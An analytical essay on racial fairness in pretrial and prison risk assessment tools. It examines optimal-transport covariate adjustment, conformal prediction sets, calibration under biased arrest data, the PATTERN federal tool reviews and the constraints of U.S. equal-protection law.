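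They give three reasons for training only on White defendants. The algorithm can't learn to distinguish the races if its training data include only one. Heavy policing of Black neighborhoods is unlikely to have inflated White defendants' records. The treatment of White defendants also provides a standard for what a fair forecast should equal.

In the White test data, the tool's forecasts turned out as follows:

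| | No violent arrest forecast | Violent arrest forecast | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violent arrest | 31,630 | 11,246 | 26% |
| Violent arrest | 1,527 | 1,975 | 44% |

The paper gives the second error rate as 0.47, but 1,527 out of 3,502 is 0.44. Forecasts of violence were wrong 85% of the time, largely because the researchers had weighted missed violent arrests heavily. They suggest that following the tool might have prevented more than 2,000 violent crimes. The table shows 1,975 correct forecasts of violence, and acting on every forecast of violence would have meant also detaining 11,246 people whom police did not arrest for violence.

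This tool forecast a violent arrest for 41% of Black defendants and 28% of White defendants. Its training data included no Black defendants, so the gap had to come from differences between the two groups' covariates.

The researchers next transported those covariates. The calculation needs a table with a row for every Black defendant and a column for every White defendant, and the computer ran out of memory at 5,000 people, so they used 4,000 Black defendants from the test data. After transport, the two groups' distributions of age, prior violent arrests and age at first adult charge looked identical.

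A court also needs forecasts for people who were not among the 4,000. For them, the researchers used random forests, another method based on decision trees, to predict each transported covariate from a defendant's original ones. These predictions give any new defendant an approximate substitute record.

### Prediction sets

A yes-or-no forecast treats a defendant with an estimated risk of 51% like one with an estimated risk of 90%. Berk and colleagues preferred conformal prediction, which can also leave a case undecided. It works in four steps:

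1. Set aside some White defendants whose outcomes are known.
2. For each of them, measure the distance between the tool's estimated probability of arrest and what happened, counted as 1 for an arrest and 0 for none.
3. Find the cutoff that 95% of these distances do not exceed.
4. For a new defendant, list every outcome whose distance from the estimate is within the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7. For a defendant with an estimated probability of 0.2, the distance is 0.2 for "no arrest" and 0.8 for "arrest", so the prediction set contains only "no arrest". At 0.5 it contains both outcomes, and at 0.8 only "arrest". (The formula in the study's appendix would reverse the distances for people who were not arrested, but the main text describes the version given here.)

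If new defendants come from the same population as those set aside, the share of sets that contain the true outcome (the coverage) will be at least 95%. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which will leave more cases undecided.

These were the shares of defendants who received each set:

| Prediction set | White | Black, transported | Black, transported and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
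| No arrest | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Arrest | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Undecided | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The first two columns agree because the researchers gave one tool two nearly identical sets of covariates. This agreement confirms that the computer solved the transport problem well. The last column is a better test, since a court would have to use smoothed records. The gap in that column is 4 percentage points, which is too large to be due to chance with 4,000 people. It could be larger for new defendants, because the researchers seem to have fitted the smoothing to the same people.

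How much the gap matters depends on what magistrates do with undecided cases. If they detained only people whose set was "arrest", they would detain 3% of each group. If they also detained everyone whose case was undecided, they would detain 42% of White defendants and 46% of Black defendants. Berk and colleagues suggest waiting for more information in undecided cases.

The table has no column for Black defendants before transport, so it doesn't show how much transport changed their prediction sets. The 28% and 41% come from yes-or-no forecasts, which are a different measure. The nearest comparable figure is in an appendix, where the tool forecast a violent arrest for 30% of transported Black defendants, but in that test the researchers had also transported the outcomes.

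The set "arrest" is also much less certain than 95% coverage might suggest. Undecided sets can't be wrong, so all the misses, 5% of White defendants, must fall among the 61% with a definite forecast. Of the White defendants whose yes-or-no forecast was no violence, 4.6% were arrested for it. The 58% with the set "no arrest" are the lowest-risk members of this group, so they can account for at most about 2.7 percentage points of the misses. At least about 2.3 points must then come from the 3% with the set "arrest", which means that roughly three-quarters or more of them had no violent arrest.

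### Are equal prediction sets fair?

*Tilted Mondrian* (2026) lists equal coverage, demographic parity, equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness among the fairness standards proposed for prediction sets. *FedCF* (2025) defines demographic parity as requiring a favorable outcome to appear equally often in each group's sets. The arraignment study meets this requirement, since "no arrest" appears in 97% of the sets in both groups. But "arrest" appears in 42% of White defendants' sets and 46% of Black defendants'. *FedCF* also reports that stricter fairness requirements make the sets larger, which in a risk tool would mean more undecided cases.

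Equal coverage was the first standard to become popular, but later experiments gave evidence against it. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to identify occupations from photographs or biographies, or emotions from recordings. Some worked alone, while others saw prediction sets. Sets with equal coverage across groups helped some groups more than others in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they raised the odds of a correct answer by 43% for recordings of women and 12% for recordings of men. Ordinary sets raised the odds by 34% for recordings of women and 36% for recordings of men.

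This happens because some groups are harder for a model to classify. To reach the same coverage for a harder group, the model has to list more possible answers, and a long list is little help. Cresswell and colleagues instead recommend giving each group lists of the same average size. Liu, Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Procedure* (2026), using language models in place of human decision makers.

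The arraignment study does well by that standard: its sets average 1.39 outcomes for White defendants and 1.43 for Black defendants. But smaller sets helped in the experiments because they usually contained the right answer for the actual case. Transported sets describe a substitute record, so equal sizes are weaker evidence that the sets would help magistrates equally with both groups.

Only 7.5% of White defendants had a violent arrest, so a tool could miss two-thirds of those arrests and still reach 95% coverage overall. Liu and colleagues also favor separate cutoffs for groups of similar outcomes, and a separate cutoff for people who were arrested would extend the guarantee to them.

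### Transport removes the age difference too

Transport replaces every covariate, so it also removes the groups' age difference. This is hard to reconcile with Berk and colleagues' opening example. If age is a legitimate reason for different forecasts, the method removes a legitimate part of the gap.

In the earlier invented age example, the tool flags 37% of group A and 26% of group B, and full transport would bring group A down to 26%. A developer could instead transport covariates separately within each age band, so that the tool flagged A's members as often as B's members in the same band. Group A's rate would then be 32%, and the remaining 6-point gap would come from its younger age mix. Someone who considers age an allowable covariate should prefer the adjustment within age bands.

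Newer methods make this kind of selective adjustment easier. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) transports covariates one at a time, in the order set by a causal graph, and includes tests on the COMPAS data. If race doesn't affect age in the graph, a developer could leave age unchanged and transport prior record among people of the same age.

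*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the predictions instead of the covariates. In its example, a school predicts students' grades. The method ranks each student against members of the same group with the same underlying ability, then averages the groups' predictions at that rank. On data about law students, this method and one that equalized the groups' predictions without considering ability both increased the typical error by about 5%. Among students of equal ability, the first method left less than 1% of the original unfairness, and the second left about 9%.

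A developer of a risk tool could use age in place of ability. The forecasts would then have the same distribution in both groups at each age, and a younger group would still have a higher average. Generali Lince and colleagues warn that their guarantee depends on the causal model, because a biased estimate of ability biases the adjusted predictions. Age avoids this problem because courts normally know it. The method also needs a lot of data, because its error bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size. Halving the bound takes about eight times as many people.

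### The same score no longer means the same risk

Suppose a tool is calibrated for White defendants and gives them an average risk of 7.5%. After transport, it will also give Black defendants an average of 7.5%. But police arrested 11% of Black defendants for violence, so a magistrate relying on the scores would expect 75 arrests per 1,000 Black defendants instead of 110. On average, the same score would correspond to about one and a half times as many arrests among Black defendants as among White defendants.

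Berk and colleagues accept this loss and write that calibration is "no longer in the mix". They argue that arrests after release depend on policing, which a risk tool can't control. If police treated Black defendants as they treat White defendants, fewer might be arrested, and the transported forecasts might be right. Berk and Kuchibhotla acknowledge that a tool adjusted in this way may underestimate Black defendants' risk under current conditions, and add that some people would consider this just.

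The adjustment is just or unjust depending on where the extra 3.5 points come from. The adjusted scores correct a distortion if unequal policing produced all of those points, but they understate a danger to other people if some of the points reflect more violence. The study can't separate these possibilities. Its authors take no position on why the racial differences exist, but they say that the recent rise in shootings, in which most victims and perpetrators were Black, is not a product of racist overpolicing.

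The error rates in the appendix are evidence that transport can copy the White results, but not that the adjusted tool works equally well for both groups. The rates are 28% and 45% for transported Black defendants, close to the 26% and 44% for White defendants. But the researchers transported the outcomes along with the covariates, so the Black arrest rate in that table is 7.5% instead of 11%. A test of the forecasts would compare them with what actually happened to the same Black defendants.

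The 95% coverage has the same limitation, because the researchers set the cutoff using White defendants' outcomes. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to keep coverage of actual outcomes. For each person, the researchers calculate the distances in step 2 above for every value of the protected trait, changing the covariates accordingly, and then combine them, for example by averaging. The prediction set is then the same whatever the person's group.

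On data about law students, the method made the prediction ranges about 9% wider and removed the differences between each student's actual and counterfactual range. It needs a causal model that can reconstruct a person's hidden characteristics from the recorded ones. It also changes both groups' prediction sets, whereas Berk and colleagues wanted White defendants' forecasts to stay the same.

### Is no group worse off?

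Their main argument for the method rests on that wish. They call the method a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, but they apply the idea to protected classes instead of individuals. White defendants get the forecasts they would have received if there were no Black defendants, and Black defendants as a class get more favorable forecasts than before.

The first half of the claim depends on which defendants the existing tool was trained on. If it was trained only on White defendants, nothing changes for them. If it was trained on everyone, White defendants' forecasts would change too, and nobody knows in advance in which direction.

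Some Black defendants could also get worse forecasts. In the five-point example, the optimal map raises three people's numbers, which lowers their predicted risk if the numbers are ages but raises it if they are prior arrests. With 21 covariates, some defendants may move toward higher risk even when the group as a whole moves toward lower risk. Berk and colleagues make no claim about individuals, but a defendant whose forecast worsened might take little comfort in the group's gain.

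The largest omission is the victims of violence. In the earlier paper, Berk and Elzarka reported that the city had 351 homicides in 2018 and that 92% of the victims were Black, and they asked whether it was fair to "discount their deaths". Most violence occurs within racial groups, so violence by Black defendants that the forecasts missed would mostly harm other Black people.

If transport lowers the share of Black defendants with a forecast of violence from 41% to 28%, the tool flags 130 fewer of every 1,000 Black defendants. Among White defendants with such a forecast, 15% were arrested for violence. If the same rate held for these 130 people, and a flag meant detention, the adjustment would spare roughly 110 of them a needless stay in jail and release roughly 20 who would be arrested for violence. Many people would accept that trade-off, and the existing tool already flags more than five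 people wrongly for each one it flags correctly. But some members of the class that the method aims to help would be worse off.

### The two assumptions

Berk and colleagues distinguish internal from external fairness. An auditor can check internal fairness from the tool's forecasts and the recorded outcomes. External fairness depends on how the forecasts would compare with outcomes if police treated Black defendants like similarly situated White defendants. Prediction parity doesn't involve outcomes, so an auditor can check it directly. For the other criteria, Berk and colleagues prove that internal fairness implies external fairness under two untestable assumptions.

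The first, rank preservation, requires a defendant's transported record to be exactly the record he would have had as a White man. Their appendix shows how this can fail when a factor missing from the data, such as a relative's imprisonment, changes how race affects a person's record. In terms of arrests, suppose one Black defendant has 4 prior arrests and another has 6. As White men, the first would still have 4, but the second would have only 1, because the missing factor added 5 arrests to his record. The White records to be matched are therefore 1 and 4. The optimal map keeps the order, so it turns 4 into 1 and 6 into 4. The group's distribution is now exactly right, but both men have the wrong record, and the second man, whose record race had inflated, gets the smaller reduction.

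Age is a more basic problem for this assumption. In an example from the appendix, optimal transport maps a 26-year-old Black defendant with two prior burglary arrests to a 22-year-old White defendant with one. Rank preservation implies that he would be four years younger if he were White. Race can't change his date of birth, so a causal comparator would also be 26.

*Fairness Through Matching* (2025) gives conditions under which the optimal transport map produces the same counterfactual as a linear causal model with normally distributed noise. Arrest counts, with many zeros and a few very large values, are unlikely to fit such a model well.

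The second assumption, ignorability, is that no unrecorded factor influences both a defendant's race or covariates and how the justice system would treat him after release. Neighborhood is a counterexample, because it is associated with race and can affect both past arrests and the chance of another. The researchers left this factor out of the tool by excluding zip codes. They call both assumptions unrealistic for most American jurisdictions and claim only prediction parity for their results.

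### Would American law allow it?

With the adjustment, the record the tool uses depends on the defendant's race. In the study's toy example, an 18-year-old Black defendant is given an older man's shorter record, while a White defendant with the same history would keep his own. American courts apply strict scrutiny to official decisions that classify people by race, so the government must have a compelling purpose and tailor its use of race narrowly to it.

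Berk and colleagues thought their use of race might pass this test, and cited the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argued that the law sometimes allows an algorithm to use race to determine which other information is reliable. If arrests are weaker evidence of crime for Black defendants, her argument could support discounting those arrests, but it gives much less support to changing a defendant's age.

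The Supreme Court has since made such arguments harder to defend. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it ruled against the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that, outside university admissions, the Court's precedents had accepted only two compelling purposes for using race: remedying specific, identified discrimination that had violated the Constitution or a statute, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. A general claim that White defendants are privileged fits neither purpose. The argument is also weaker because the study takes no position on what caused the racial differences, and a court would want to know exactly what discrimination the adjustment was supposed to remedy.

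The claim that White defendants lose nothing addresses the Court's objection that admissions are a competition in which a benefit to some applicants harms others. But in *Johnson v. California* (2005), the Court applied strict scrutiny to the temporary racial segregation of prisoners even though the state said the policy affected all races equally. A White defendant just above a threshold could also complain that the same record would have put him below it if he were Black. Berk and Kuchibhotla rejected training separate tools for Black and White defendants partly because treating the groups differently is "legally suspect", but transport also treats them differently, at a later step.

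In the Harvard case, the Court ruled on admissions, not risk tools. A city that adopted the adjustment in 2026 would still have to defend it under the Court's stricter reasoning. The city could expect little federal support, because an executive order of April 2025 made it national policy to eliminate liability for unequal effects as far as possible.

A narrower adjustment would have a better chance. If investigators had documented discriminatory arrests by a particular police department, a city could discount those arrests and leave age and other covariates alone. It could also change the tool for everyone, as Berk and Elzarka did when they reduced the weight of violent arrests in the training data. Two defendants with the same record would then get the same forecast, although a court might still ask why the developers had trained the tool only on White defendants.

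## Whether a rearrest and a risk score mean the same in each group

Berk and colleagues gave up calibration because rearrests depend partly on how police treat people. This also affects the other adjustments, which use arrests either as the outcome or as part of a defendant's record. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, adjustment can leave or remove a gap in forecasts for reasons unrelated to who offends.

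### Equal offending, unequal chances of arrest

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, all the same age, and 240 in each group will commit another crime within two years. Police will arrest half of those 240 in group A and a quarter in group B. A tool considers only whether a defendant has a prior arrest. It estimates the risk of rearrest as 15% for those who have one and 5% for those who don't.

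| | Defendants | Will offend again | Police will rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, prior arrest (score 15%) | 700 | 210 (30%) | 105 (15%) |
| Group A, no prior arrest (score 5%) | 300 | 30 (10%) | 15 (5%) |
| Group B, prior arrest (score 15%) | 100 | 60 (60%) | 15 (15%) |
| Group B, no prior arrest (score 5%) | 900 | 180 (20%) | 45 (5%) |

Each score exactly matches the rearrest rate in both groups, so the tool is calibrated. But at each score, members of group B are twice as likely as members of group A to offend again. If the tool flags everyone with a prior arrest, it will flag 490 of the 760 people in group A who won't offend again (64%), compared with 40 of the 760 in group B (5%).

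The raw gap in flags is 60 percentage points. Adjusting for age leaves it unchanged, which could mislead an auditor into concluding that group A is more dangerous. Adjusting for prior arrest removes the gap, which could mislead an auditor into concluding that the tool treats equally dangerous people alike.

In general, let $S$ be the score and $d_g$ the share of people in group $g$ who offend again and whom police then arrest. If police never arrest the innocent, and $d_g$ is the same at every score, then

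$$P(\text{offends again}\mid S=s,\,G=g)=\frac{P(\text{rearrest}\mid S=s,\,G=g)}{d_g}.$$

A tool calibrated to rearrest is therefore also calibrated to offending only if $d_A=d_B$. Researchers can't check this equality from court records, because the records don't include crimes that led to no arrest.

### Distorted arrests or different offending

Many crimes do not lead to an arrest. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) cites FBI figures for 2017, when police cleared 45.6% of violent offenses and 17.6% of property offenses by arrest. Victims never report most crimes. In 2017, the arrest rate for Black Americans was at least twice the rate for White Americans in every category except drunk driving, liquor violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery, it was about seven times as high.

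Mayson distinguishes two explanations for these differences. Police may arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, which distorts the data, or the groups may commit a particular crime at different rates. Marijuana is her example of distortion, since Black and White people use it about equally but police arrest Black people for it much more often. Homicide is better evidence of a real difference because researchers can count deaths without relying on arrests, and firearm homicide rates have been higher in Black communities in recent decades. Mayson attributes such differences to segregation and a lack of resources and opportunity, and rejects the idea that any race has an innate tendency to commit crime.

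The two explanations call for different responses. If arrests are distorted and nobody can correct them, she argues, officials should not use them to predict crime at all. If offending rates really differ between the groups, a tool that ignores the difference will miss more crimes by members of the group with the higher rate, and most of the victims of those crimes will belong to that group too.

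Mayson worked as a public defender in New Orleans, where, she writes, police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. Three prior arrests therefore indicated little about a Black man except that he lived there, but were a serious warning sign for a White man. A tool that does not use race would give both men the same score. She suggests that a tool could instead weight arrests differently by race, which would make it more accurate and lower Black defendants' average scores.

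Some developers have found the pattern she describes. Richard Berk and Marie VanNostrand, using different data, each found that past misdemeanor convictions predicted serious arrests less well for people of color than for White people. For a similar reason, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission replaced past arrests with convictions in its model, although this made the model less accurate.

But weighting arrests by race only corrects for differences in how well they predict *rearrest*. In the invented example, a prior arrest triples the risk of rearrest in both groups, so adding each person's group to the tool's inputs would not change the scores. Mayson's more direct solution is to predict something other than arrest, which she acknowledges is hard in practice.

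More data can even make the problem worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that developers should leave out a covariate if, after controlling for the model's other inputs, it is positively correlated with arrest and negatively correlated with offending, or the reverse. Suppose the residents of a heavily patrolled neighborhood offend slightly less than people elsewhere with the same records, but police arrest them more. Adding neighborhood to a model will improve its predictions of rearrest and worsen its predictions of crime, but a developer who tests the model against arrests will see only the improvement.

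### Estimating the offenses that police missed

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure how much unequal enforcement affects risk scores. They used court records from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012, which identify each person, so researchers can assemble complete local histories. They drew samples of 10,000 people from these records and calculated four scores for each: the two Public Safety Assessment scores for new arrests and new violent arrests, Virginia's pretrial score, and a British reconviction score called OGRS3.

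The chance that an offense leads to arrest was estimated from two national surveys. In one, people report their own drug use, drug selling and drunk driving, and whether police arrested them. In the other, crime victims report property crime, assault, robbery and sex offenses, including who committed them and whether an arrest followed. Black and Hispanic men were more likely than White men to be arrested for drug offenses and drunk driving they had committed. Racial differences in arrest rates were generally larger among men than among women.

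The researchers then divided the number of arrests by the arrest rate. For example, if police make an arrest for one in 20 drug offenses, 100 arrests imply 2,000 offenses, of which 1,900 are missing from the records. The researchers assigned the missing offenses at random to people of the same race, sex and age group, with more going to those who already had arrests for that type of crime. This gives an estimated distribution of offenses in each group, though it can't show what any individual did.

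Finally, they matched Black and White people by sex, age and history, measuring history first by recorded arrests for each type of offense and then by recorded and estimated offenses together. The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were, on average, than those of matched White people, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offenses |
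|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial score | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The new-arrest score runs from 1 to 6, so 7.1% of its range is about a third of a point. The average difference would be that large if one in three Black defendants scored a point higher than their White match and the rest scored the same.

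Some increase was almost inevitable. Suppose police make an arrest for one in 10 drug offenses by Black men and one in 20 by White men. Among men who have each committed 20 drug offenses, Black men will then average two arrests and White men one, so a tool that counts prior cases will score the Black men higher. The study's main contribution is therefore its estimate of how large the increase was, which depends on several uncertain assumptions.

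The surveys are national, while all the court records come from one county. People may misreport their own offenses, and victims may be wrong about who attacked them. For the main results, Zilka and colleagues also assigned every missing offense to someone in the sample, although people with no arrest record must have committed some of them. When they estimated that share from the data instead, the gaps were slightly smaller. Varying the other assumptions made little difference to the Black–White results. They also tested what would happen if police were two, three or five times as likely to arrest Black people as the surveys suggest, and at five times the gaps roughly doubled. But they did not test smaller racial differences in arrest rates, so it is less clear how small the gaps could be than how large.

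They also matched on age very coarsely, with one band for people aged 18 to 29 and another for everyone older. Some of the difference in either column could therefore come from age, as with ProPublica's age bands. This matters less for the increase between the columns, because both used the same bands.

For Hispanic people, matching on estimated offenses barely changed the gaps. This is not good evidence that unequal enforcement leaves their scores unaffected, because the victim survey included too few Hispanic people. The researchers instead assumed that Hispanic people had the same arrest rates as White people for every offense except drug offenses and drunk driving.

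The study also compares only what people did in the past, so it can't show that Black and White people with the same estimated history will offend equally often in future. But it does show that matching people on arrests can hide most of a difference in scores between people with similar conduct. Zilka and colleagues recommend that developers discount arrests for offenses such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest is likely to vary widely between groups.

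### Problems with the COMPAS records

The data that researchers use to test fairness methods has problems besides undetected crime. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe others in *It's COMPASlicated* and argue that computer scientists should stop treating such data as a reliable benchmark.

Some of these problems affect the outcome. ProPublica's two-year follow-up counts arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, which a judge making a pretrial decision has no reason to consider. The length of the follow-up also differs between people who were rearrested and people who weren't. Researchers can observe rearrest only for people who are free. If judges release Black defendants only when they seem especially safe, those released will have a lower rearrest rate than Black defendants as a whole would, and a tool's calibration may look different than it would if everyone were free.

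The data on race and the covariates can be unreliable too. One study that Bao and colleagues cite found that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except the people they described as Black. COMPAS asks whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighborhood, and the answer may depend on racial stereotypes as well as on crime.

These problems weaken any conclusion about error rates or calibration in the Broward County data, including the results of the matching and causal studies described earlier. They affect the raw gap in scores less, because an auditor can measure that gap without knowing who was rearrested, although errors in recording race would still distort it.

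The same score can also lead to different treatment. Mayson describes Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky's pretrial tool. Judges in rural, mostly White counties responded to the scores differently from judges in urban counties with larger Black populations, and the tool's introduction mainly benefited White defendants. An audit of only scores and rearrests would not have detected this.

### Are arrests for violence more reliable?

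One reply to these criticisms is that tools should predict arrests for violence, which are less distorted than arrests for minor offenses because a robbery or stabbing usually has a victim who wants the police to act. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp take this view and, according to Mayson, regard arrest for a violent offense as a valid measure, free from racial skew in law enforcement. Mayson takes no position on whether they are right.

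The FBI figures give the reply some support, because police make arrests for a much larger share of violent offenses than property offenses. When the chance of arrest is high for everyone, the ratio between groups can't be as large. If police arrest 80% of one group's offenders, they can arrest at most 1.25 times that share of another's, but if they arrest 5%, the ratio could be 10. The Harris County results fit this pattern. Matching on estimated offenses increased the gap by 3.8 percentage points for the violence score and 6.0 for the general one. Zilka and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to drug and drunk-driving arrests, which affect the general score more.

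More than half of the violent offenses known to police in 2017 did not lead to arrest, so enforcement could differ substantially between groups. Bao and colleagues cite research by Riccardo Fogliato and others which found that the chance of arrest for a violent crime still varies with characteristics of the offense, including race. These differences could make arrest data overstate or understate a group's violence. If police solve fewer violent crimes in Black neighborhoods, for example, arrests will understate violence by the people who live there.

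It also matters which arrests count as violent. For the federal prison tool PATTERN, officials count arrests for weapons offenses as violent, along with homicide, assault, robbery and sexual assault. Police often find an illegal gun by stopping and searching someone, so weapons arrests depend on whom they decide to search. An auditor who wants the least distorted outcome should probably leave these arrests out.

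Violent arrests are also rarer and harder to predict. Among men whom PATTERN's general scale placed in the higher-risk categories, 68% had some kind of recidivism within three years. Among those whom its violence scale placed in the higher-risk categories, only 32% had a violent arrest in that time. Predicting violence may therefore reduce distortion but produce more false alarms.

### Checking calibration in the federal prison tool

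The National Institute of Justice checks PATTERN's calibration by group in official reviews, which the First Step Act of 2018 requires every year. Its fourth review, published in August 2024, covered 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019. Men and women each have a general scale, which predicts any rearrest or return to federal custody, and a violence scale. The review's counts give these three-year rates for men:

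| Risk category | White, any recidivism | Black, any recidivism | White, violent arrest | Black, violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 9% | 12% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 19% | 24% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 32% | 43% |

PATTERN's general scale overpredicts recidivism for Black men relative to White men, and its violence scale underpredicts it. If PATTERN were calibrated, the rates for the two groups would match in every row.

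These categories are broad, so Black and White men in the same category may have different average scores. The Institute therefore also fits a logistic regression to the exact scores:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta s+\gamma_g,$$

where $p$ is the probability of recidivism, $s$ is the score, and $\gamma_g$ is the difference between group $g$ and White people with the same score. If the scores mean the same thing in every group, each $\gamma_g$ is zero. A negative value means that the scale overpredicts recidivism for that group relative to White people. Another version lets $\beta$ vary by group, which can reveal errors that grow or shrink along the scale.

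PATTERN can be too harsh or too lenient, depending on the group and the outcome. At the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than White men to have any recidivism, but 4.9 points more likely to be arrested for a violent offense. Black women were 7.9 points less likely than White women to have any recidivism and 1.6 points more likely to be arrested for a violent offense. The largest error for men on the general scale was for Native Americans, whose recidivism rate was 12.5 points higher than that of White men with the same score.

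PATTERN's general scale fails the tests of both calibration and equal error rates, so we can't excuse these results by citing the conflict between the two. If we treat the medium and high categories as forecasts of recidivism, the false positive rate was 41% for Black men and 19% for White men. Those forecasts were also correct less often for Black men (66%) than for White men (72%).

Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programs, and another five if they stay in the minimum or low category on both scales. Overprediction on the general scale can therefore prevent someone from earning the extra five days.

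Criminal history could partly explain why the two scales err in opposite directions. It contributes up to 40 of the 109 possible points on the men's general scale, but only up to 15 of 71 on the violence scale. If a long record is weaker evidence about Black men, as Mayson found in New Orleans, the scale that gives records more weight should overpredict more. The review doesn't test this explanation.

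Unequal policing would change the meaning of both errors. In the high category of the violence scale, 43% of Black men and 32% of White men had a violent arrest. By the formula for $d_g$, the two groups would have offended equally often if police were about 1.34 times as likely to arrest a Black man who committed violence as a White man who did. If the true ratio was lower, the Black men in this category offended more often than the White men. On the general scale, a higher chance of arrest for Black men would make the overprediction worse, because their lower rearrest rate would correspond to even less offending. An auditor who can't measure the chance of arrest can still report the break-even ratio, so readers can judge whether it is plausible.

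### Correcting the scores

Two of the Institute's consultants and a statistician who joined them in 2023 have tested a way to improve PATTERN's calibration. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, add a penalty to the usual procedure for choosing a tool's weights. The procedure normally looks for the weights $\beta$ that best fit the recorded outcomes. Theirs minimizes

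$$-2\log L(\beta)+\lambda F(\beta),$$

where $L(\beta)$ is the likelihood of those outcomes given the weights, and $F(\beta)$ measures how much the relationship between score and rearrest differs by race. They allow this relationship to be curved, so the penalty can respond to errors that affect only part of the scale. When the curves match, $F$ is close to zero. The developer chooses $\lambda$, and a larger value gives more importance to matching them.

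The penalty alone could produce perverse scores, such as a lower one for someone with a more serious record, so Hester and colleagues also require the score to rise with a more serious criminal history and fall with more participation in rehabilitation programs.

They report that the new scores were better calibrated across racial groups. To check whether the new scores ranked people less accurately, they used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with a rearrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. A coin flip would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The overall AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.77. It fell by 0.01 for Black and White people and by 0.02 for Hispanic people, but did not change for Asian or Native American people.

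That is a small loss for a tool whose errors at the same score reach several percentage points. AUC alone can't reveal those errors, because it depends only on how a tool ranks people. If a developer added 10 points to every Black person's score, the AUC among Black people would stay the same even though their scores would mean something different.

When base rates differ, predicting the average rearrest rate for everyone would not calibrate the model for each group, so Hester and colleagues are wrong to claim that perfect calibration would reduce the model to this. Among the men in the 2024 review, 50% of Black men and 43% of White men had some recidivism, so the same score for everyone would correspond to different rates. A tool that used race could be calibrated for each group without becoming less accurate. At least part of the loss of accuracy therefore comes from requiring the same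 score for people with the same record, which is a legal and moral choice.

Like Mayson's proposal to weight arrests by race, the penalty makes scores mean the same thing only with respect to rearrest. In the invented example, $F$ is already zero, so the penalty would change nothing, even though the same score means twice as much offending in group B.

Correcting for that would require better information about outcomes. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction that could replace rearrest in PATTERN. This would exclude arrests that never led to a conviction, but it wouldn't add crimes that police never detected. Bao and colleagues point to research in which asking people about their own offenses gave a more accurate measure of crime and violence. Researchers could estimate $d_g$ for each group by interviewing people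 confidentially after release, as long as both groups were equally willing to admit what they had done.
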